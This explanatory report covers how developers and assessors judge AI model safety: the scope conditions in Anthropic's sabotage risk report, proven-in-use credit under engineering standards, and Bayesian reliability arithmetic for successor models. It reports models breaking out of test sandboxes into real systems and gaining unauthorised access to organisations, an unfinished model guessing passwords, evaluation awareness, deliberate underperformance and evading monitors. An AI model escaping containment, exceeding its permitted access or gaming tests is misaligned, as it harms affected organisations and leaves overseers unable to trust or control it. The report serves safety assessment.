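Outsiders can detect some of these changes. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly gives models from ten developers the same 542 biology prompts, which range from harmless to extremely dangerous. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows mostly steady results between 6 October and 5 November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A claim about a safeguard therefore needs a date and, where possible, a version number.

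### Propensities, oversight and conditions of use

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) warned that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly affect alignment behaviour. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's propensities have changed. For example, a short round of training that makes a model less likely to refuse harmless requests might also change how it treats harmful ones.

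Unlike a capability limit, a propensity does not carry over safely to a weaker model. Anthropic's higher alignment risk rating for Sonnet 5 is an example. A successor can also improve in some propensities and worsen in others. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 but did worse on tracking, surveillance and influence operations. The claim "It refuses harmful requests" is therefore too broad for one entry, and an assessor should divide it by subject and type of use.

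Safety claims that depend on oversight are more like those that depend on a capability limit. If monitors catch a strong model that is trying hard to hide its actions, they will probably catch a weaker one using the same methods, but a stronger model might evade them.

A condition of use is a rule or a technical barrier, but whether it holds can also depend on the model, as two announcements in July 2026 showed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

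This prompted Anthropic to review records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test that used another company's environment, then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anyone who assumed these environments would keep the models away from real systems was wrong. In OpenAI's case, the barrier had held only until a model could find and use the flaw. Testers should therefore try to break out of a sealed environment again before putting a more capable model in it.

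### The scope table for Claude Opus 4

The most detailed public list of lapse conditions is in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic finished in October 2025. The report assesses Opus 4 for sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not negligible. It presented the report as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, this was the first time a model developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

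Anthropic lists 13 claims that the report relies on and gives at least one example of what could undermine each. These examples are meant to prompt further investigation, and the report still applies if that investigation settles the doubt. The table below lists seven of the claims and what Anthropic found when it applied them to Opus 4.1, a later version of the model.

| The report relies on | What could undermine it | Finding for Opus 4.1 |
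|---|---|---|
| An alignment audit of every widely used model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, except for small patches that use less than 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute | Anthropic ran a lighter audit before release |
| Tests that can detect dangerous capabilities | A new method that lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the report's sabotage tests | No change |
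| No new capabilities that would make the audit ineffective | A gain in reasoning equal to at least three months of early-2025 frontier progress, or far more reasoning outside readable text | A moderate gain in overall agentic capability and no significant change in how the model reasons |
| Capabilities roughly as high as the training would suggest | Ability on risky tasks that peaks early in fine-tuning and then slowly falls without a clear explanation | Consistent with expectations |
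| Many people who can see what the model does | Fewer than 25 technical staff with a meaningful view of its behaviour in a risky setting | The same informal oversight |
| No major government that relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | A credible report that a government using Claude relies on any language model in this way | No change |
| Gradual progress | At least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the previous model, or pretraining gains equivalent to five times the compute | A moderate improvement, with some details redacted |

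Compute is the amount of calculation used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Each attempt is called an episode.

The exception for patches has two conditions. The extra training must use less than 5% of the fine-tuning compute of a model that Anthropic has already evaluated, and Anthropic must not expect the patch to change alignment behaviour. The second condition matters more, because the same footnote contains the warning about small amounts of fine-tuning. It also requires Anthropic to make a judgement about alignment behaviour, which is what an audit would test. On a strict reading, a developer could not use the exception for successive unevaluated patches, because each patch has to start from an evaluated model.

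The condition about failure rates concerns new methods, such as a better way of prompting a model, which could undermine the report even if Anthropic released nothing. However, a model could improve greatly on tests it usually fails without meeting the condition. If Opus 4 succeeded in 10% of attempts on some test, another model would have to succeed more than 55% of the time to more than halve the 90% failure rate. A rise from 10% to 50% would not meet the condition, although the model would be five times as likely to succeed. For tests like this, an assessor should also set a limit on the success rate.

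The limit of three months of progress refers to an amount of improvement, so faster progress would reach it sooner. Anthropic measures this improvement from Opus 4, so gains over several releases add up. It measures the fivefold increase in training from the previous model in significant use that the report covered. Three successive models could each have four times as many training episodes as the one before, a 64-fold increase overall, without any of them reaching the fivefold limit. The condition about reasoning would probably stop the report from covering all three, which is a good reason to have both kinds of limit.

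Anthropic also says how much work some changes would require. For a new fine-tuned model, repeating part of the original audit may be enough if the results are similar to or less concerning than those for Opus 4. The report would need a full revision and new approval if a model's abilities improved by much more than three months of progress, or in most cases where a model did far more of its reasoning outside readable text. If a model's abilities fell without explanation, Anthropic would probably investigate whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

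### Why the report covers Opus 4.1 but not two other models

Anthropic went through all 13 claims and concluded that the report still covered Opus 4.1 despite the changes since Opus 4. For six of the claims, it noted only that the release changed nothing. Most of these were about the company's security, its research practices or who used Claude.

The most important new evidence came from the lighter audit, which included simulated scenarios run by an automated auditor, a published set of misalignment tests and a sabotage test. None of these gave a major new reason for concern. Anthropic thought a lighter audit was enough because it expected the way it had built Opus 4.1 to preserve most of Opus 4's behaviour.

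Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had also come out by the time Anthropic finished the report. Anthropic excluded Sonnet 4.5 from the report's coverage because it had additional capabilities and showed more evaluation awareness than the earlier models, and excluded Haiku 4.5 because of evaluation awareness alone. An audit that was adequate for Opus 4 may not be adequate for a model that more often recognises that it is being tested.

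Anthropic thought the report would need at least minor revisions to cover the two models, but this did not mean that either was dangerous. Until someone revises the report or writes a separate assessment, the old conclusion is not evidence either way about the new model.

The table of lapse conditions does not mention evaluation awareness by name. The closest entries cover whether the audit can detect dangerous goals and whether a model's new capabilities make the audit less effective. Anthropic could exclude Haiku 4.5 because it had written down the underlying claims as well as examples of what might undermine them. An assessor with only the numerical limits might have missed the problem.

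### Which conditions people can check

Four of the conditions involve measurable quantities: the compute in a patch, the number of training episodes, the number of staff who can see a model's behaviour, and the failure rate on a test. Most of these figures are available only to the developer. The public cannot fully check even the comparison between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, because Anthropic redacted some of the details.

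Progress in reasoning is harder to measure. The condition refers to three months of early-2025 progress but does not specify which tests to use or how to combine their results. Other conditions depend entirely on people's judgement about whether a way of reasoning is "qualitatively different", whether a report about a government is credible, and whether experts review a model's work in enough depth to notice serious problems.

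Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change along with the system and its context. The exclusion of Haiku 4.5 supports their view, since Anthropic cited no numerical limit. But judgement without numbers makes it easy to keep postponing a decision. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. In the exercise with expert teams, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic could announce in advance that a score of 5, for example, would trigger a full review, and still order one at a lower score if something else looked worrying.

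Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed Anthropic's Opus 4 report internally, and METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed it externally. Both sets of reviewers had access to the redacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) identifies the extension to future models within a stated scope as part of the argument under review. Outsiders could therefore examine the rules for later models as well as the conclusion about Opus 4.

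Outside checks of individual models are often narrower. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to judge whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research at Anthropic. METR did not set out to verify the model's compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies, or assess its alignment. An assessor who knew only that METR had tested the model might assume the tests covered much more.

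The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked any outside group to check its biology judgement on Mythos 5.1. They proposed that an independent assessor see all the non-public data, question the company and publish a conclusion. Part of the biology assessment for Opus 5.5 is carried over from Mythos 5.1, so the same check would have strengthened the evidence for both models. An assessor's list should therefore record who checked each claim and what information they had.

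## Checking whether an operating record qualifies for credit

Some claims on an assessor's list will rely on past use, such as several months in which the previous model caused no serious trouble. Safety engineers have rules for when such a record can replace other evidence, which they call giving "credit" for the record. The rules differ between industries but share five conditions, and a new AI model fails most of them.

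### What the standards allow

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electronic safety systems, normally requires engineers to follow set methods for avoiding systematic faults, which are design errors rather than wear or breakage. Engineers can skip those methods for a component that is "proven in use". According to Omron's *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*, which reproduces an IEC explanation from 2005, they must still meet the rules on hardware architecture, calculate the rate of dangerous random failures, and make the system respond properly when it detects a fault.

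IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets separate conditions for reused software, only at safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2. Engineers must document every combination of input data, sequence and timing that will occur in the new use, and show that each occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency, on identical hardware.

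Refineries and chemical plants follow IEC 61511, where the equivalent term is "prior use". EEMUA's *Prior use*, an industry association's definition, requires enough verifiable experience from very similar applications. This can be routine for simple devices such as sensors and valves. A plant operator keeps a list of approved devices, adds one after enough good experience and removes any that perform badly.

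The conditions are stricter for logic solvers, the computers that decide when to shut a process down. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, which accepts prior use as evidence for programmable logic solvers only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. At SIL 2, a formal assessment must also show that the system "does not use artificial intelligence". The IEC has since replaced that edition. Its drafters cannot have had language models in mind, but the same list includes trusted modules, coding standards and protection against changes to the code, so they probably wanted software that people could inspect and keep fixed.

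*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes the proven-in-use argument as an exceptional way to bypass the development process in ISO 26262, a standard carmakers use. At the strictest level, the component must have had less than one incident per billion hours.

Carmakers also have a newer route for existing software, based on how it was developed rather than how it has performed. Under ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), engineers grade the software's provenance and complexity, each on a three-point scale. ISO does not recommend using software with the worst grade on both. It defines complexity partly by how hard the software is to understand and verify, so a language model might well get the worst grade for complexity. The developer would then have to show that its process followed a recognised standard, or that any gaps were acceptable.

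DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, lets an applicant use "service history" to meet some of its objectives. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) examined this option for the FAA in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*. They found that the standard gives no numerical criteria, so the applicant and the authority have to agree on each case.

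### The five shared conditions

The record must belong to exactly the item that engineers want to reuse. Otherwise, they could credit one product with another's good record. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the software's binary, the compiled file that a computer runs, must be identical. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) tells users to keep records of firmware revisions, because a year of use under one product name may be several shorter records.

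A modification normally ends the credit, even if it fixes a fault. Schäbe and Braband (2015) write in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that engineers usually have to treat a component as a different one after a bug fix. Aviation guidance is a little more flexible. Mutuel and colleagues explain that an applicant may still use the history after correcting a safety problem if the applicant can show that the problem had no systemic cause. The applicant loses the credit if the fault came from a poor development process and the correction could introduce new defects.

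The new use must also resemble the old one, both in which kinds of input occur and in how often each occurs. Suppose a device fails only on one unusual input, which used to make up one in 10,000 of its operations. If that input makes up one in ten operations in a new application, the device will fail a thousand times as often. Comparing operating profiles could also have saved Ariane 5. IEC 61511 also requires engineers to identify any features they will not use and show that these are unlikely to interfere with safety.

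The record must cover enough use to rule out luck. For the most critical items, one scheme that Mutuel and colleagues compare requires at least two years and over a million hours of use in aircraft or other safety applications. Alternatively, an applicant can combine over 100,000 such hours with over 10 million hours in fields such as banking and telecommunications. About eleven hours of this less relevant use can therefore replace one relevant hour, but it cannot replace all the relevant hours. When applicants add up hours from many copies, at least one copy must also have run long enough to support a claim that the product is stable.

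An operating record may show no failures only because nobody noticed them, so failure reporting matters. The 61508 Association expects users to have a formal system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones. Under aviation guidance, assessors should examine how people detect and record problems, judge their severity and distinguish software faults from other causes. Applicants must also explain any rising trend in problem reports.

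Missing detail in an operating record can make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records of a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. Such a monitor can fail by intervening when it should not or by missing a real hazard. If the record shows that a failure occurred but not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. Some outcomes are also hard to classify. If the car brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether braking was necessary.

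Finally, engineers must analyse every difference between the old and new conditions, since even a small one may matter. According to the IEC explanation that Omron reproduces, they must show by analysis and testing that hidden systematic faults are still unlikely enough for the required SIL. They can then claim credit only for the functions and interfaces that qualify. The worked example in ISO's road-vehicle standard (2012) puts the analysis of changes before the target failure rates. This order is sensible because a failure rate means little until the assessor knows that it comes from a comparable product.

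### Why looser arguments fail

Hendrik Schäbe of TÜV Rheinland, an inspection company, and Jens Braband of Siemens wanted to find the minimum requirements for a proven-in-use argument. They found the conditions in some earlier approaches very restrictive, so they started from a more general mathematical model.

In the model, a program turns each history of inputs into an output. Most histories produce correct outputs, but a small set produce wrong ones. The program is deterministic, but its inputs arrive more or less at random, so occasionally a history produces a wrong output. How often this happens depends on the mix of inputs. If the errors are rare and independent, and the pattern of inputs stays the same, failures occur at a steady average rate, so engineers can estimate the future rate from the past one.

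Schäbe and Braband derive three requirements for crediting an operating record. First, all the components must be similar and must have been used in similar environments that are typical of the intended use. Second, all failures must be observable and recorded. Third, the record must show how long each unit was in use and when it was out of service. Schäbe and Braband accept nothing less because these are the ordinary requirements for a good statistical sample. Changing the program changes which inputs cause failures, and changing the environment changes how often those inputs arrive. An unrecorded failure makes the estimated failure rate too low.

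They test the idea on two of the accidents described earlier. They estimate that the Therac-25 machines had run for about 50,000 hours without a known failure by the day before the first overdose. IEC 61508 would have required 300,000 hours for even a SIL 1 claim, so the record was far too short, even if it met every other condition. For Ariane, they suppose that the guidance unit worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. That was also too little experience, and the new trajectory would have invalidated the argument anyway.

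### The dispute over software

Some engineers doubt that software should get credit for its operating record. Valves wear out at different times, so a thousand valves in service show how often valves fail, whereas software errors are present from the start. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* explains that these errors usually come from mistakes in the requirements or the code, and that nobody can test software exhaustively. The development process is therefore widely seen as the most important factor in software quality, and a period without failures may only mean that the software has not yet received an input that triggers an error.

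Schäbe and Braband agree that software does not fail by itself, but argue that the physical system running it does, and that the triggers of failure are random enough for statistics to work. They are closer to the sceptics than they appear, because they set their condition on the environment out of the same worry about untried inputs.

Others accept the statistics but want stricter rules. In July 2013, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University told a mailing list for safety engineers that the conditions in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 were too lax. A German committee had drafted replacements with help from Bev Littlewood, an expert on software reliability. The committee wanted to ensure that the future use would have the same relevant statistical properties as the recorded past use, and that the record was accurate. The IEC's 2016 specification contains one such condition, the one about relative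 frequencies.

Andy Loebl of Oak Ridge National Laboratory replied by recalling a company that argued its software was suitable for new American reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure (Loebl, 2013, *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*). The notes he collected while studying the claim include a different objection, that reliable software can still be dangerous. Ariane's software did exactly what its specification required. An AI model can also cause harm by doing just what a user asked, and an error log might not record it.

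The alternatives to relying on past use are also disputed. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 18 experts and a survey of published criticism of two certification standards. It quotes one expert's view that "belief in the effectiveness of DO-178C and similar standards is superstition". Software can probably earn credit for past use, but only for inputs that people can show are like the old ones. Showing this is manageable for a program that reads a pressure sensor, but much harder for one that accepts any text.

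### A new model, and an old model in a new setting

The table applies the five conditions to two common changes. In one, a developer replaces a model but keeps the same users and tools. In the other, the developer keeps the model and gives it new users or tools.

| Condition | New model, same setting | Same model, new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Identified and unchanged item | Fails, because the weights differ | Met if the weights, standing instructions, settings and filters are the same |
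| Comparable operating profile | Uncertain, because people may soon bring harder tasks | Fails for the new kinds of use |
| Enough use | Fails on the day of release | Met only for the part of the record that resembles the new use |
| Adequate failure reporting | Met if the existing monitoring would catch the new model's failures | Needs checking, especially if new tools can do harm outside the conversation |
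| Analysis of every difference | Fails, because nobody can read changes in behaviour from the weights | Partly possible, because the developer can list the new tools and permissions |

A new model therefore gets no proven-in-use credit from its predecessor. Strictly, the same is true after a short round of fine-tuning. Anthropic's warning that small amounts of fine-tuning can change alignment behaviour supports this strict reading.

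The condition about identity also affects the record of a single product. Anthropic revised Fable 5's safeguards in August 2026, so its record from June onwards covers at least two configurations. To assess how the product behaves with the later safeguards, an assessor should count only the use after the change.

For an unchanged model in a new setting, the assessor can split the record by type of use. Suppose a programming assistant has suggested commands for a year, with a person reviewing each one, and its developer now lets it run commands by itself. If the developer kept the suggestions, the record is good evidence of how often the assistant proposes harmful commands for similar tasks, but poor evidence of how often harm will follow, because nobody is there to reject bad suggestions. The assistant may also act differently when it sees the results of its own commands and can try again.

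Even an unchanged model in an unchanged setting can fail to meet Schäbe and Braband's requirements. Their argument assumes that triggers arrive more or less at random in a stable pattern. Ordinary users' mistakes fit this assumption fairly well, but attacks don't, because attackers search for inputs that work and then share them. A model could go months without a serious misuse case and have hundreds in the following week. A model that misbehaved only when it expected to escape notice would also break the assumption. An operating record is therefore much better evidence about accidental errors than about misuse or deliberate deception. Randomness in how a language model picks its words is less of a problem, since Schäbe and Braband say that engineers can treat internal sources of chance like external ones.

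### What can still earn credit

A safeguard's operating record may qualify for credit with a new model even if the old model's own record does not. The case is strongest for a filter that reads only users' requests, if its version and settings are the same and the new model receives similar requests. The case is weaker for a filter that reads the model's answers, because the new model may phrase them differently. There is almost no case for crediting the record of a probe that reads the model's internal activity.

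The filter's record must also meet the condition on failure reporting. False alarms are easy to find because users complain about them, but a dangerous request that gets through may leave no trace. To count the misses, the developer has to examine a sample of the requests that the filter allowed. The record also needs to report false alarms and misses separately, as it does for Salako and Muhammad's driving monitor.

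A development process can have a record too. If a company's checks before release have repeatedly caught serious problems, that is some reason to expect them to catch the next one. But this record is measured in releases, so millions of conversations with one model still count as one release. Anthropic's two most capable lines had six releases between May and November 2026, which is a small sample even if the company did not change its process. In IEC 61511, evidence about the manufacturer's quality management accompanies evidence about the product's performance but does not replace it. An assessor should treat evidence about a developer's process the same way.

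### Do the rules suit systems that change every month?

One objection is that engineers wrote these rules for small components that stay the same for years. Under them, an AI model would get no credit for its predecessors' use, however long and trouble-free. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* makes a similar point about machine learning in general, which is that IEC 61508 requires a long record of use, for example a year or more, with no changes to the software, and this prevents developers from improving a component quickly by retraining it.

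The rules are hard to meet even for the products they suit. Mutuel and colleagues worked through the decisions an aviation applicant would face and found that most paths end with the applicant discarding the service history. They proposed an easier method that treats the product as a black box, but it needed further research before anyone could use it.

A developer without credit can still release a model if it supports its claims in some other way, so the objection is right about the credit but overstates the consequences. BIC Magazine's *Approved equipment selection creates reliability* (2017) quotes the later edition of IEC 61511, which accepts either prior use or compliance with IEC 61508 as evidence for choosing a device. The rules prevent a developer from counting months of uneventful use of an old model as use of the new one.

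An operating record can also be given partial credit. Salako and Muhammad describe work by other researchers that uses safe operation before a change as evidence of safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. For a new AI model, that assumption is often in doubt. Another approach, called confidence bootstrapping, limits a system to low-risk use at first and widens its use as safe experience builds up. This suits AI better because a popular model gathers experience quickly, but it works only for harms that would show up during the early stages.

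Developers can also be less strict when less is at stake. The IEC, for example, allows credit for reused software only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. A short record from a slightly different model might support a claim that a shopping assistant rarely quotes the wrong price, but it would not support a claim that a model will not help someone make a biological weapon.

Past failures are useful for testing later models even when past successes don't qualify for credit. For example, testers can put every later model in the situation that led an unfinished version of Opus 5 to guess passwords.

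## Calculating how much confidence an old record can give

An operating record that gets no formal credit is still evidence, and an assessor can estimate how much confidence it gives. The calculation starts from the number of uses with no observed failure, then adjusts for unnoticed failures and for the chance that the new model is worse than the old one.

Suppose a developer sells a model that carries out tasks on people's computers, and one of its safety claims is that the model will not delete files without permission. Customers have given it a million tasks, and nobody has reported an unauthorised deletion. The developer has now trained a successor and run it on 10,000 test tasks, with no unauthorised deletions.

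### What a clean record supports

Suppose the old model deletes files without permission in a fraction p of its tasks, and the tasks are independent. The model completes one task safely with probability 1 − p, and n tasks with probability (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. The assessor looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had a probability of only 5%, the conventional threshold for a surprising result. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, that happens when np = 3, so p = 3/n.

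At 95% confidence, the million clean tasks therefore support a failure rate of at most 3 in a million for the old model, and the 10,000 clean tests support at most 3 in 10,000 for its successor. The successor's limit is a hundred times higher because it has a hundredth as many clean results, not because anything here suggests it is worse. It would need a million clean tasks to support the same limit as the old model. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

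Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% means software worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This is not quite the same as a 95% probability that the software is within the limit. To calculate that probability, an assessor uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior (a belief about the failure rate before seeing the record) and updates it with the evidence. If the assessor starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the two methods give almost the same number.

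A limit of 3 in a million may still be too high for a popular product. If customers gave the model 10 million tasks a day, the limit would allow 30 unauthorised deletions each day. A system with no failures over some period also has only an even chance of getting through another period of the same length without a failure, according to an earlier result cited in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence* (Littlewood and Wright, 1995).

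One reported deletion in the million tasks would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 in a million. To bring the limit back to 3 in a million, the model would need to complete about 1.6 million tasks in total with no further failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim. If the developer retrains the model to fix the fault, the count strictly has to start again.

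For very rare failures, the number of clean uses needed soon becomes impractical. A limit of one failure in a billion uses would take 3 billion clean uses. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Failures that nobody noticed

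The limit of 3 in a million assumes that customers would have reported every deletion. Suppose they would have reported only one in a hundred, because few people check for missing files. The record then limits the rate of reported deletions to 3 in a million, so the limit on all deletions is a hundred times higher, or 3 in 10,000. In general, if people report a fraction d of failures, n uses count as n × d fully checked ones. The million tasks therefore count as 10,000 fully checked tasks. If software checked every file after each of the successor's tests, the old record provides no more evidence than those tests do.

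A small, careful check can give stronger evidence than a large record that nobody examined. If reviewers picked 20,000 of the million tasks at random, checked them thoroughly and found no deletions, that sample would support a limit of 1.5 in 10,000, half the limit that the whole record supports when people notice one failure in a hundred.

The developer also has to estimate the share of failures that people notice. Testers could stage 300 deletions and count how many the usual monitoring catches. If it caught 3, the best estimate would be 1%, but at 95% confidence the true share could be as low as about 0.27%. The million tasks would then provide only as much evidence as about 2,700 tasks in which every failure would be noticed.

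Tests can miss failures too. A test oracle is the means of telling a correct result from a failure. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) consider it unlikely that testers could be certain their oracle was perfect. If another AI model grades the successor's 10,000 tests and misses half of the failures, those tests provide as much evidence as 5,000 perfectly graded ones.

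### Doubt about whether the new model is as safe

Suppose customers would have reported every deletion after all, so the assessor is 95% sure that the old model's failure rate is at most 3 in a million. The assessor is also 90% sure that the successor's rate is no higher than the old model's. If both beliefs are correct, the successor's rate is also at most 3 in a million.

There is a 5% chance that the old model exceeds the limit and a 10% chance that the successor is worse than the old model. In the worst case these never occur together, so the chance that at least one is true is 15%. The assessor subtracts this from 100% and can be at least 85% confident that the successor's failure rate is no more than 3 in a million. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) and *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised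 Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) both use this subtraction.

A longer record can reduce the 5% but not the 10%. After 100 million clean tasks, the assessor could be practically certain that the old model met the limit, but the guarantee for the successor would still be only 90%. The assessor can get nearly the same guarantee without more tasks by accepting a looser limit. The original million tasks support a limit of about 7 in a million at 99.9% confidence, which gives a guarantee of 89.9% for the successor at that limit. Beyond this point, more evidence about the old model adds almost nothing, and the developer should look for evidence that the two models are alike.

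The 90% is usually the weakest number in the calculation. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had put a number on such a belief, though they thought it might be feasible. For a simple bug fix, they suggested an assessor could cautiously use 50%, since programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. In the example, this would lower the guarantee to 45%.

*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (Bedford, Quigley and Walls, 2006) describes several biases that affect expert judgements. Experts may have an interest in a particular answer, as a developer's staff do shortly before a release. They may also start from an earlier estimate and adjust it too little, which is easy to do when they already have the last model's assessment.

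Past releases could supply some evidence, but there are few of them. Even if each of the last six models had been no worse than the one before, the reasoning used for clean tasks would support a success rate of only about 61%, at 95% confidence. A developer would need 29 such releases in a row to support a rate of 90%.

### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

The assessor still has to combine the old record with the successor's own 10,000 tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference can do this, but it needs a prior that covers every possible pair of failure rates for the two models. Nobody could justify a prior that detailed, and the choice of prior can change the answer a great deal. For example, Littlewood and Wright used priors that gave more weight to very low failure rates than the prior that produced the even odds mentioned earlier. Under their priors, a product that had survived 10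 million demands had a better than 90% chance of surviving 10 million more.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor asserts only what the evidence can support, such as the 95% and the 90% in the example, instead of choosing a single prior. The method then considers every prior that fits these assertions, updates each with the test results, and reports the least favourable answer. The least favourable prior is the most pessimistic reading of the evidence that the assessor's statements allow. It does not describe what the assessor believes, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

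The table applies the method to the example. It compares the confidence that the simple formula gives for the successor's 10,000 clean tests alone with the guaranteed confidence from those tests and the old record together.

| Claim about the successor's failure rate | Tests alone | Tests and old record |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 in 10,000 | 95% | 99% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 94% |
| At most 3 in a million | 3% | 85% |

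The old record helps most with the strictest claim, which the tests can hardly address. The 85% is the same as before the tests, because a model that failed in 4 of every million tasks would almost certainly pass 10,000 tests, and so would one that failed in 3. A clean result therefore does not help to tell them apart. All the support for the strictest claim comes from the old record and the belief that the successor is no worse.

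The right-hand column also depends on customers having reported every deletion. If they noticed only one in a hundred, the old record supports a limit of 3 in 10,000 at best. The successor's tests already support that limit with 95% confidence, so the assessor cannot guarantee that the old record adds anything.

#### Replacing an old system with a better one

Littlewood and colleagues developed this approach for cases such as a nuclear plant that replaces a safety system with a new one built to the same requirements. Regulators in several industries accept arguments that a new product is no worse than an existing one. US medical regulators call this substantial equivalence and applied it to the Therac-25. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to know how much the belief that a new system is no worse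 than the old one could contribute to a claim about the new system's reliability.

The calculation gives the worst case for the new system's average failure rate. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before the new system is tested, the worst case is about 11%, because it might fail every time if either belief is wrong. The worst case drops to about 0.5% after 10 tests without a failure, and to 0.104% after 1,000.

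The same calculation for the file-deleting model gives a worst case of 15% before testing and about 9 in a million after the 10,000 clean tests. The least favourable prior puts the doubtful 15% of belief on a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, because a model that failed half the time could not have passed the tests, and a failure rate of 4 in a million would barely raise the average.

More tests cannot bring the worst case below 3 in a million, because the assessor has said nothing about lower rates. Littlewood and colleagues suggest two ways around this limit. The assessor can describe in more detail how likely each failure rate is for the old system, or state a probability that the old system is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Zhao and colleagues point out that a claim of perfection can be plausible when a design is simple enough for its makers to have got it right. Such a claim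 might be plausible for a rule that stops a model from writing to certain folders, but hardly for the model itself.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using what is known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. This prior is the worst case before testing, but clean tests then make the assessor too optimistic. They shift belief towards very low failure rates that the old system might have had but the new one may not share. In one of their examples, after 100,000 clean tests, this shortcut gives an average failure rate of about 9 in a million, while the worst case is 26 in a million.

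#### When a longer record lowers the guarantee

The order in which the assessor forms these beliefs can also matter. Suppose the assessor settles on the 90% before looking at the old model's record. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old model was excellent, and an excellent model is harder to match. Salako and colleagues found that a long enough record can therefore reduce the guaranteed confidence in the successor. In an example with figures for self-driving cars, the guarantee peaked after roughly 500 million clean miles in the old conditions and then fell.

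The least favourable prior in this example amounts to believing that the new system is inadequate exactly when the old one is superb. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would rarely support this belief, and they agree. But the assessor's statements do not rule it out, so the assessor has to add a statement that does and support it with evidence. For example, the assessor might have reason to think that the chance of an improvement does not depend on how good the old system was. An assessor can also avoid the problem by deciding on the 90% after seeing the old record, as in the file-deletion example.

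### Records from several earlier models

A developer with several successful models might argue that its process reliably produces safe ones. Zhao and colleagues examined this kind of argument for conventional software. In their model, a development process produces a series of programs, each with its own failure rate, and some of them are perfect. The assessor uses the performance of earlier programs to estimate how often the process produces a perfect one.

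The result depends on which beliefs the assessor states in advance. If the assessor states only one, such as a 5% doubt that the process produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time, no amount of failure-free use reduces that doubt in the worst case. If the assessor also states a belief about a 99% success rate, failure-free use does reduce the doubt. The table shows how far the 5% doubt then falls in a simplified version of the model, which Zhao and colleagues offer as an illustration, not a realistic case.

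| Earlier programs | Clean uses of each | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Having more programs made a great difference, but using the same ten a hundred times as much made almost none, because 10,000 uses without a failure had already shown nearly all that could be learned about each of them. A developer's record therefore has to be counted in releases, however many conversations each model has handled.

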